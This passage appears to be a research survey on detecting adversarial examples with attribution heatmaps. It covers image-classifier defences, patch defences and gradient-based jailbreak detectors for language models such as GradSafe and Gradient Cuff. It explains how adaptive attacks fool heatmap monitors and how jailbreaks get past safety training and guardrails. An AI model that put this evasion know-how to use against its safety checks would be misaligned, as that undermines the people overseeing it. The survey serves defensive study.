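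The reply to Carlini also relies on very few successful attacks. At β = 60, only 13 of 4,264 attacked images fooled VGG-Face, and AmI detected ten of them. Changing β affects only the second copy of the network, so it can't explain why 1,320 images fooled the original network in the other run. If both runs used the same images, at least 1,307 (about 54%) of the 2,441 images missing from the β = 60 count must have fooled VGG-Face, compared with 0.3% of the images included in that count. Ma and Ye do not explain the difference.

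They also found that AmI's results depended on the operating system and the software framework. It detected none of four adversarial examples in one set-up and two of four in another. These counts are tiny, but a security check should give the same result on any computer.

### Fooling the classifier and the heatmap together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested attackers who did take the heatmap into account. These attackers had full access to the classifier and to the explainer, the method that draws the heatmap. They searched for an image with a chosen wrong label and a heatmap close to that of the original image. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two networks, and four kinds of explainer:

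| Explainer | How it makes the map | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Attack success, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Takes the derivative of the class probability | 100% | 100% |
| CAM | Combines feature maps from the last convolutional layer | 100% | 100% |
| MASK | Searches for a small region that the prediction depends on | 98% | 96% |
| RTS | Uses a separate network trained to predict the map | 100% | 100% |

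These rates count how often the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker chose, and its average confidence in that label was at least 98%. To judge whether the maps looked normal, Zhang and colleagues compared the areas highlighted before and after the attack, dividing their overlap by the total area highlighted in either map. The average was above 0.5 for every explainer, a threshold often used for a match in object detection, and above 0.9 for RTS. They got similar results on a competition-winning skin-cancer classifier, where a sensible heatmap might lead a doctor to trust the diagnosis.

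An attacker who restores the original image's heatmap might still be caught by a detector that compares heatmaps with normal ones for the predicted class. But Zhang and colleagues also made heatmaps resemble a random patch or the map of an image from an unrelated class, and the attacks still produced the wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases. An attacker could therefore presumably imitate a typical map of the wrong class, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this against automatic heatmap detectors such as ML-LOO or the SHAP detector.

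Feature squeezing caught the joint attacks about as often as ordinary ones until the attack was adapted to evade it as well. Its image-smoothing check then caught 3% of the attacks aimed at RTS, down from 99%. The heatmaps looked as normal as before.

They attribute this to each explainer capturing only one aspect of the network's behaviour, which leaves the attacker free to change the rest. The plain gradient was the hardest to imitate, probably because an attacker must use the gradient to change the label and so has difficulty keeping it unchanged.

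The completeness of integrated gradients gives a more exact version of this conflict. If the original image is the reference, the attributions for the attacked image must add up to the change in the score:

$$f(x^*)-f(x)=\sum_i \Delta m_i\;\le\;\sum_i|\Delta m_i| .$$

Here x\* is the attacked image and Δm_i is the attribution of pixel value i. An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class from 0 to 1 must therefore produce attributions whose absolute values sum to at least 1. But if that total is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet input, each attribution is less than 0.00001, which is too small to see in a heatmap. The defender also doesn't have the original image, so they can't compute this map.

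An attack aimed at one explainer usually failed to produce normal maps with another. This table gives the average difference between the maps of the original and attacked images, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ResNet-50:

| Map compared | Attack aimed at gradient | Attack aimed at CAM | Attack aimed at MASK | Attack aimed at RTS | Attack on classifier only (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
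| CAM map | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK map | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS map | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several different explainers together. They did not test this, and they warn that an attacker could target all of them at once. Explainers also often disagree about harmless images, which could make detection less reliable. The five explainers in the ensemble of Vardhan and colleagues all work backwards through the network, so they may be easier to fool together than the four more varied explainers in this table.

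Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training of the explainer itself, retraining RTS to give clearly different maps for an image and its attacked version. Afterwards, joint attacks no longer produced normal-looking maps, and the maps of harmless images hardly changed. But this works only for explainers that can be trained, and they tested it only on RTS.

### Why heatmaps are fragile

An attacker can also change a heatmap without changing the predicted label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) did this for 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, with heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation. Perturbations too small to see moved the highlighted area away from the object. The researchers worry that this could mislead a doctor who uses the heatmap of a scan to decide where to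 take a biopsy.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new heatmap would show. They gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and another image a heatmap that read "this explanation was manipulated". The method worked on six kinds of heatmap and four networks. In their main test, with 100 images for each kind of heatmap, no predicted label changed and the network's outputs changed only slightly.

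Small input changes can alter a gradient map sharply because of the model's curvature. For example, at (1.00, 0.99) the output of the two-input model f = max(x₁, x₂) depends only on x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the map highlights x₁. If an attacker raises x₂ by 0.02, the output rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the map highlights x₂. ReLU networks contain a huge number of such corners, where the gradient jumps, so a small change to the input can cross many of them.

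Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. They consider two images p and p₀ that give the same output, and a gradient map h scaled to length 1. Then

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0),$$

where λ_max is the greatest curvature of the surface on which the output stays constant, and d is the distance between the images along that surface. A map can change a lot if the surface bends sharply, or if the path along the surface is long even though the images are close together.

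They therefore compute the heatmap from a smoother copy of the network, which replaces each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(sz))/s. The smaller s is, the more gently the function bends. In the two-input example, s = 1 gives a gradient of about (0.502, 0.498) before the attack and (0.498, 0.502) after it, so the map hardly changes. The original network still classifies the image. In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. The drawback is that the map now describes a slightly different network, and in the example it no longer shows which input determines the output.

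Fragile heatmaps make it easier for an attacker to give a misclassified image a normal heatmap and so evade a detector. They also let an attacker give correctly classified images abnormal heatmaps, which would cause many false alarms. Sarpong and Commey list manipulation among the well-documented failures of attribution methods.

### More stable heatmaps through training

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that a well-chosen, fairly large learning rate makes gradient maps more stable without extra computation. The learning rate sets the size of training steps. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as hw²/2, where h measures how sharply the loss curves. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w, which is closer to the minimum only if h is less than 2/η. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves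 the maximum curvature at which training can settle.

This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas heatmaps depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are linked because each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a small change to either can have the same effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, that larger learning rates also reduce the expected input curvature.

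They measured how far an attacker could turn the direction of a gradient map while keeping the output nearly the same, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The networks learned from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: map sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
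| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Explicit gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For the ResNet-50, the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 means the attacker could turn the map by about 6 degrees instead of 36, although results varied widely. Training with the explicit penalty made the maps nearly as stable but took about four times as long. The vision transformer gained much less because its maps were already fairly stable.

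The improvement often doesn't extend to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives each part of the image. Transformers normally use softmax to make these attention weights add up to one, and large learning rates can concentrate them on a few places and make them easier to shift. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative restored the improvement, but only with suitable activation functions. The replacement also rules out reusing existing pretrained weights.

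Mehrpanah and colleagues used small datasets and did not test attack detection. Stability could help a detector by preventing attackers from manipulating the maps of correctly classified images. But a detector also needs the map to change when an attack changes the label, so a map that stayed the same under every small perturbation would be useless for detecting these attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained RTS to make its maps change when an attack changes the label.

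### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Flagging an attacked image seems easier than working out its correct label. But Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Suppose a system classifies a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within distance ε of x. The new classifier can then handle any attacked image x̂ within ε/2 of x:

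1. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier uses its label. This label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in that range.
3. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system labels it correctly and the classifier uses that label.

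The new classifier is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims by adding up each detector's rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, then subtracting the total from 100% to get a minimum robust accuracy. This minimum was 75% for one CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45. The best classifier known at the time had 30%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers better than any that existed. One of the two exceptions was an attribution-based detector for ImageNet, whose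 reported results implied a classifier with only 30% robust accuracy, when the best classifier had 55%.

The same check raises doubts about the ensemble of Vardhan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it had 15% ordinary errors, at most 2% missed attacks and about 1% false alarms. If those figures held against every attack at the largest budget tested, ε = 0.3, they would imply a classifier with about 82% robust accuracy at ε = 0.15. The leading model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.7%, at about a fifth of that budget. Vardhan and colleagues almost certainly didn't achieve such a large advance unintentionally, so the detection rates probably hold only for the attacks they tried.

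According to Tramèr, most of the implausible claims come from testing only fixed attacks, but a weak adaptive attack can also mislead researchers. One MNIST detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another, and the low miss rate shows that the attacks tested were weak.

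The theorem does not prove that any particular detector fails. Searching every image near x̂ is far too slow for a deep network, so the classifier exists only in principle. A good detector would be less surprising if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones.

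Detection may also have an advantage, since under the theorem a detector could handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. The best certified defences, which come with proofs of robustness, show almost exactly this factor of two. The proof of the theorem requires a measure of distance in which two steps never take you further than their combined length. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, doesn't have this property, so the theorem does not cover the patches that Tao and colleagues used to test AmI.

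## Masking what the heatmap marks

A defender can mask the features with the highest attribution, usually by making them black, and run the classifier again. If the answer changes, the defender can either flag the input as a possible attack or accept the second answer as the corrected one. Correction is harder because the unmasked part of the input must still contain enough evidence for the right answer. Token Highlighter applies a similar idea to the words in a language model's prompt.

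Masking should work best against adversarial patches, which confine the attacker's changes to a small visible region, such as a printed sticker. The attacker can set the pixels in that region to any values. Suppose the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of ±0.01 receives a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5. A sign attack with ε = 0.02 shifts the score by 2. A patch can change each pixel inside it by 0.5, so a patch of 400 pixels also shifts the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2. Resetting those 400 pixels to grey removes the patch's whole shift, but resetting 400 pixels after the sign attack reduces the shift by only 0.08.

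The heatmap also shows where the patch is. With grey as the reference, every pixel in the patch has an attribution of 0.005 and every other pixel has zero. After the sign attack, all 10,000 pixels have the same attribution of 0.0002.

### Masking individual pixels

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) ranked pixels by integrated gradients, with a black image as the reference. They blackened a growing share of the pixels with positive attribution, starting with the highest-ranked. They treated an input as suspicious if blackening only a few pixels changed its predicted label.

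They tried this on faint perturbations of MNIST and ImageNet images, and on three patches added to 1,000 ImageNet images. Two of the patches covered a quarter of the image and aimed for the labels "banana" and "toaster". The third measured 50 × 50 pixels and aimed for "baseball". The patches fooled the classifier on 347, 376 and 747 images respectively. The table gives the share of images whose label changed after masking:

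| Attack | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| C&W | 53% | 97% |
| Banana patch | – | 99.7% |
| Toaster patch | – | 98.1% |
| Baseball patch | – | 99.2% |

Masking works better against patches than against FGSM or PGD. But it also changed the labels of a third of harmless ImageNet images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a defender who flagged every label change would get about 330 false alarms for each attack. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the labels of 18% of the harmless images.

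The high rates for DeepFool and C&W may have little to do with attribution. Both attacks leave the image barely inside the wrong class, so almost any further disturbance could push it back. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would have been a useful control.

Jha and colleagues also state a theorem that if a smaller mask changes the label, the largest will too, so only the largest needs testing. This assumes that removing features with positive attribution always pushes the model further from its answer, which isn't true of models in general. One counterexample is a model with the score 0.2 − 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 1.6x₁x₂, whose sign determines the class. At (1, 1) the score is 1, and integrated gradients attributes 0.4 to each feature. Setting one feature to 0 lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the class, but setting both to 0 gives 0.2 and changes it back.

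### Blacking out a suspected patch

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) tried to restore the right label as well as detect the patch. The defence is called digital watermarking because removing a patch resembles removing a watermark from a photograph. It computes a map with guided backpropagation, keeps the pixels above a threshold, discards areas that are too small, and blackens the areas that remain. It assumes that influential pixels are densely packed inside a patch but scattered in a natural image.

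Hayes tested it on 400 ImageNet images with the network VGG-19. These are the shares of successful attacks that the defence undid:

| Share of the image covered | Patch made for one image, chosen label | Toaster patch made for any image | Patch made for one image, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 63% |
| 5% | 93% | 76% | 40% |
| 10% | 67% | 54% | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | 9% | 14% |

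The last column is lowest for small patches because its attack stops as soon as the label is wrong, which leaves a weaker signal in the map. For large patches, much of the difficulty seems to be finding them. When Hayes gave the defence the patch's location and let it fill the gap from the surrounding pixels, it undid 66% to 69% of the attacks in the first two columns, even at a patch size of 25%.

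The defence also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%, a relative drop of 12%. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) reports an even larger drop of 22.8% and explains that the saliency map of a clean image marks the real object, so the defence damages the evidence the classifier needs.

Hayes found that an attacker could get around the defence simply by scattering the altered pixels. When these pixels still made up 2% of the image but could lie anywhere in it, the share of attacks the defence undid fell from 98% to 5%. Hayes nevertheless concluded that an attacker confined to one small region could not get past the defence.

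Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that such an attacker could. They built the defence into the attack and ignored the masking step only when computing gradients, as Weng and colleagues had done with rounding. They also retested local gradient smoothing, which dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Even with patches confined to the corners of the image, robust accuracy collapsed:

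| Defence and attacker | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital watermarking, attacker ignores it | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking, attacker adapts | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Local gradient smoothing, attacker ignores it | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing, attacker adapts | 14% | 5% | 3% |

According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), failures like these inspired many defences that come with proofs. The first was by Chiang and colleagues themselves and needs no heatmap. For each possible patch position, it lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could have. If the correct class has the highest score throughout those ranges for every position, no patch of that size can change the label.

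### Pasting the suspected patch onto other images

A heatmap highlights something in every image, so a defender needs a way to tell a patch from an ordinary object. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) relies on many patches being universal, meaning they force the same label on almost any image. It finds the influential region with Grad-CAM and subtracts the regions that also support other likely classes. It then pastes what remains onto 100 clean images and counts how many receive the same label as the suspect image.

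A large harmless object could also change the labels of those images by covering what was there, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same shape. If the region changes many labels but the noise leaves the classifier confident, SentiNet flags the input. It caught 98.5% of attacks that used a toaster patch covering about a quarter of the image, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. In a video of a banana next to a printed patch, it caught the patch in 93.7% of frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the frames without one. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a self-driving car.

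Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, retested SentiNet on ImageNet with patches covering 5% to 7% of the image and got much weaker results. SentiNet caught 73% of attacks, with 7.7% false alarms. They attribute the misses to the subtraction step, which can delete the patch if it also appears in the maps of other classes.

Jujutsu averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) and blurs the result to keep a single bright pixel from distorting it. It draws a box around the brightest point, covering about 20% of the image, and pastes the contents onto the least influential part of each of two clean images. If the model then gives both images the same label as the original, Jujutsu covers the box in the original and has a generative network repaint it. If the label stays the same after repainting, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false. On ImageNet it caught 96.9%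 of attacks with 1.7% false alarms.

Repainting matters because a patch may hide part of the object. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a drumstick "toaster" with the patch visible, "monitor" with the patch covered, and "drumstick" only after repainting. Repainting raised the share of attacked images classified correctly from 75.2% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 48.1% to 64.6% on photographs of celebrities.

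Both teams tested attackers who tried to hide the patch from the heatmap while still changing the label. The best of these patches did both about 10% of the time against SentiNet. The best against Jujutsu succeeded 4.9% of the time, down from 99% on undefended networks. Chou and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict because a patch must influence the prediction to work, and Grad-CAM measures that influence.

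These tests probably understate what an attacker can do. The attack required the patch to disappear from the map, but a patch can get past Jujutsu's search if some other region is brighter. Chen and colleagues also reduced the attack's computation by averaging 5 noisy copies instead of 50 and training on 200 images instead of 2,000, but one patch still took about 18 days to make. A different attacker, who designed patches to survive partial covering, succeeded 48% of the time when Jujutsu repainted half of the pixels in the box and 22% when it repainted all of them.

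SentiNet and Jujutsu both depend on the patch forcing the same label on other images. SentiNet was not designed to handle patches made for a single image, and Chen and colleagues had "very limited success" when they extended Jujutsu to attacks that accept any wrong label.

### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

*IAP* (2025) challenges the assumption that a patch has to stand out by describing patches that people can hardly see. These got past all six defences tested, including Jujutsu and digital watermarking, with high success rates, while an ordinary visible patch succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time. The patches were made in advance on the undefended model, so they didn't need to be adapted to each defence.

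*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) covers the pixels associated with the most influential "concepts", visual patterns that an explanation method extracts from the network. It reports higher accuracy than PatchCleanser on both attacked and clean images, without needing to know the size of the patch. But PatchCleanser's protection is proven, whereas *Concept-Based Masking* leaves attacks on the explanation method to future work. This is a serious gap, given that attacks adapted to digital watermarking broke that defense.

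*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) applies the idea to robots. Its defence compares the camera image with the position measured by the robot's own sensors. If the two disagree, it uses SmoothGrad to find the image regions that contribute most to the disagreement. The map also highlights the robot's body, so the defence excludes the area where the body should be. It then blocks the remaining regions in steps, checking the disagreement after each one. Because the map explains the disagreement and not the model's chosen action, it gives a reason to suspect these regions other than their influence on that action.

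*CertMask* (2025) places masks to cover every possible patch position instead of relying on a heatmap. Its guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like, but the defender must know the patch's size in advance.

### A heatmap with a proof

Wang and Jia (2026) prove in *EnsembleSHAP* that if an attacker changes the label by changing a few features, some of those features must be among the ones the heatmap ranks highest. The proof applies to random-subspace classifiers, which divide the input into d features, such as words or square cells of an image. The classifier gives a base model only k of these features at a time, with the rest masked, and repeats this with thousands of random groups. It then outputs the label that the base model predicted most often.

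The importance of feature i for the winning label ŷ depends on how the groups containing it vote:

$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr\big(i\in z,\ h(z)=\hat y\big)=\frac1d\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y\mid i\in z\big).$$

Here z is a random group of k features and h(z) is its vote. Credit for each vote for ŷ is divided equally among the features in the group, so the scores add up to ŷ's share of the vote. Wang and Jia prove that these scores rank the features in the same order as Shapley values computed for the whole classifier.

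Suppose the defender reports the e features with the highest scores. The certified detection size is the largest number r such that, for every attack that changes at most T features and changes the label, at least r of the changed features are in the report. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the original label leads by a share Δ of the votes, the attacker must switch at least Δ/2 of the votes to the other label.
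2. A group can change its vote only if it contains a changed feature. The total importance of the changed features for the new label must therefore rise by at least Δ/(2k).
3. An unchanged feature can gain importance only through groups that it shares with a changed one. With groups of 5 out of 100 features and one changed feature, this is only 4% of its groups.
4. If the rise is large enough, the changed features can't all rank below the unchanged ones.

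Suppose a picture is divided into ten cells and the model classifies each cell separately. It labels eight cells "cat" and two "dog", so the majority vote is "cat". To make "dog" win, the attacker must change at least four cells, which makes the vote six to four. Each of the six "dog" cells now has an importance of 0.1 for "dog", and the others have zero. If the defender reports the top five cells, at most two can be the original "dog" cells, so at least three must be cells the attacker changed. The certified detection size is therefore 3, or 75% of the changed cells. If the defender reports only two cells, both could be unchanged, so the certified detection size is 0.

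With more than two classes, the first step of the proof can fail. Suppose the votes are six for "cat", four for "dog" and none for "horse". An attacker who turns three "cat" votes into "horse" votes makes "dog" win by four to three, although "dog" has gained no votes. The changed cells have zero importance for "dog". According to the published formula, at least one of them must be in the top five, but unchanged "dog" cells take the first four places, and the changed cells only tie for fifth with the unchanged "cat" cells. A sound formula would have to account for votes that the original label loses to third classes.

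### What the guarantee covers and costs

Wang and Jia tested the method on images divided into cells of 14 × 14 pixels, with 95% of the cells masked in each run. The defender reported the top 5% of cells. The last three columns give the average share of changed cells that the formula certifies would be in the report:

| Images | Accuracy with no attack | 1 cell changed | Up to 3 cells | Up to 5 cells |
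|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| Imagenette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

All three datasets have more than two classes, so these figures depend on the faulty step and may be too high.

They may also include many images that no attacker could flip. One changed cell takes part in 5% of the votes, so it can't overturn a lead of more than 10 percentage points. Five changed cells take part in about 23%, so they can't overturn a lead of more than about 45 points. For an image with a larger lead, the guarantee is true only because no successful attack exists. Such images also tend to have the highest certified rates, because a large Δ strengthens the bound. The rate for images that an attacker can flip is probably lower than the average.

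Five cells are also a small area. A 50 × 50 pixel sticker touches 16 to 25 cells, depending on its position. A faint perturbation spread over the whole image touches all of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The defender also can't use the guarantee to tell whether an attack has taken place, because the classifier produces a top 5% for harmless images too.

Most of the computation goes into the classifier, which ran the base model 10,000 times per image in these tests. The heatmap reuses the votes from those runs, so computing the scores takes only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds in the text experiments. Certification takes another 0.24 to 0.35 seconds per image. Because the votes are a random sample, the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

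Wang and Jia also attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. The ten words the defender reported included 84% of the replaced words in short film reviews (SST-2), 53% in news items (AG News) and 29% in longer film reviews (IMDb). With ordinary Shapley values for the base model, the figures were 86%, 52% and 24%, so the new scores were not much better at locating the attack in practice.

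They then deleted the 10% of words with the highest scores and classified each text again, much as Jha and colleagues did with pixels:

| Texts | Unattacked texts whose label changed | Attacked texts whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| IMDb | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| AG News | 17.5% | 90.5% |

Wang and Jia count high numbers in both columns as a success, as evidence that the heatmap finds the words the classifier relies on. The middle column is also the false-alarm rate for a defender who treats a changed label as a sign of attack.

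## Tests on language and vision-language models

The attacks by Wang and Jia could only make text classifiers give a wrong label. A large language model writes a whole reply, and the usual attack on it is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training so that it answers a request it would normally refuse.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't adjust a token by a small amount such as 0.01. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, so software can compute gradients with respect to the embeddings. But these gradients describe the effects of tiny changes to those numbers, which no user could make by typing. Attackers are also usually not held to a perturbation budget. A jailbreak can rewrite a request completely, so the first-order formula for small changes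 doesn't bound its effect.

Judging whether an attack has succeeded is also harder, because someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Many researchers search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as successful if they find none. Others ask another language model to judge the reply. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and reports an average success rate of 76.7% by phrase matching but 46.4% with GPT-4 as the judge. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) adds that phrase matching can miss a harmful answer that begins with an apology, and that judging models have their own biases.

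Many jailbreaks read like ordinary language, so a perplexity filter can miss them. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which works well against GCG, an attack that appends a string of odd-looking tokens. With this filter, Vicuna-7B refused every GCG prompt but only 1.4% of the fluent prompts from another attack, AutoDAN. Three gradient-based defences are meant to do better, and each takes the gradient of a different quantity.

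### GradSafe: gradients of the model's weights

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that reply. It takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, so it doesn't produce a heatmap of the prompt. The gradient shows how training would change the weights to make "Sure" more likely. If the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, making it agree to any of them should require undoing much the same safety training, so the gradients for harmful prompts should be similar.

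The method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts.
2. Cut every weight matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B-chat. In each slice, average the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference direction.
3. Measure each prompt's cosine similarity to the reference. Keep the slices where the average for the harmful prompts exceeds the average for the harmless ones by more than 1. About 200,000 slices (8%) pass.
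4. For a new prompt, average the cosine similarities over these slices, and flag the prompt if the result is above 0.25.

The gap has to be large because the reference is an average of the same two harmful gradients. Even if these were equally long and at right angles, each would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average. A gap above 1 is possible only if the harmless gradients point partly in the opposite direction from the reference.

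Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. They compared it with other methods, including Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | ToxicChat: unsafe prompts caught | ToxicChat: flagged prompts that were unsafe | XSTest: unsafe prompts caught | XSTest: safe prompts flagged |
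|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 14.5% | 81.5% | 43.0% | 5% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 83.1% | 47.5% | 97.0% | 11% |
| Llama-2, asked directly | 82.2% | 24.1% | 99.0% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 39.6% | 74.4% | 82.5% | 15% |
| GradSafe, using Llama-2 | 66.7% | 75.3% | 95.0% | 13% |

When asked directly, Llama-2 classified three quarters of the safe XSTest prompts as unsafe. Its gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts much better than its answers did. This signal seems to come from safety training. GradSafe scored 0.936 with the chat version of Llama-2 and 0.574 with the version that had no safety training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.44.

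XSTest contains short, plain requests, so these results are weak evidence about jailbreaks. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a more relevant test, with six kinds of jailbreak on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this kind of evaluation, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the guardrail and the model then gives a harmful answer. GradSafe blocked 37% of the attack prompts, but the average attack success rate fell only from 9.98% to 9.80%.

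The detector stopped 95% of AutoDAN prompts, but only 2% of these succeeded without a defence, so the model must already have been refusing nearly all the prompts that the detector blocked. The detector stopped fewer than 1% of attacks from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns and succeeded 23% of the time. A detector that relies on the model's own safety training may well miss the same attacks as the model.

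Llama Guard did only slightly better when it checked the prompts, with a success rate of 9.20%. GradSafe took 3.2 seconds per prompt and 51 GB of extra memory, compared with 0.7 seconds and 22 GB for Llama Guard. This outside test of GradSafe is not neutral, because *SelfGrader* proposes a competing guardrail.

### Gradient Cuff: the slope of a refusal loss

Gradient Cuff measures how easily a small disturbance makes the model refuse. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

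$$\phi(x)=1-p(x),$$

where p(x) is the probability that the reply contains a refusal phrase. The loss is therefore high when the model complies. Because language models choose words partly at random, the detector samples ten replies and uses the share without a refusal phrase, f(x), as its estimate.

Sampling and phrase matching have no usable derivative, so the software estimates the slope by trial. It adds a small random vector to all the token embeddings, samples ten more replies and records how much f changes. Doing this in ten random directions u_i gives

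$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{f(x\oplus\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i,\qquad \mu=0.02,$$

where ⊕ means adding the same vector to every token's embedding. The detector rejects a prompt if f(x) is below 0.5 or if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would refuse at most 5% of a validation set of harmless prompts. They had found that random disturbances often brought back the refusal of a jailbreak prompt but rarely affected a harmless one.

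They tested the method with 100 harmful instructions, each rewritten by the six attacks, and 100 harmless questions from a public chatbot site. On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 25.7% by phrase matching, and from 46.4% to 13.0% with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often Vicuna-7B or its defence refused:

| Defence | Harmless questions | All jailbreaks, average | GCG | AutoDAN |
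|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 5.8% | 40.1% | 100% | 1.4% |
| SmoothLLM (combines replies to altered copies of the prompt) | 0.0% | 41.3% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Erase-Check (looks for harm in shortened copies of the prompt) | 86.2% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 4.0% | 77.3% | 73.0% | 83.0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 3.4% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 49.2% |

Gradient Cuff did about as well as Llama Guard 2 in these tests, without needing any training. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it refused 88.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 76.0% for Llama Guard 2. On Vicuna-7B, most of the improvement came from checking the slope. The undefended model refused 23.3% of jailbreaks, and checking only whether f(x) was below 0.5 raised this to 29.6%.

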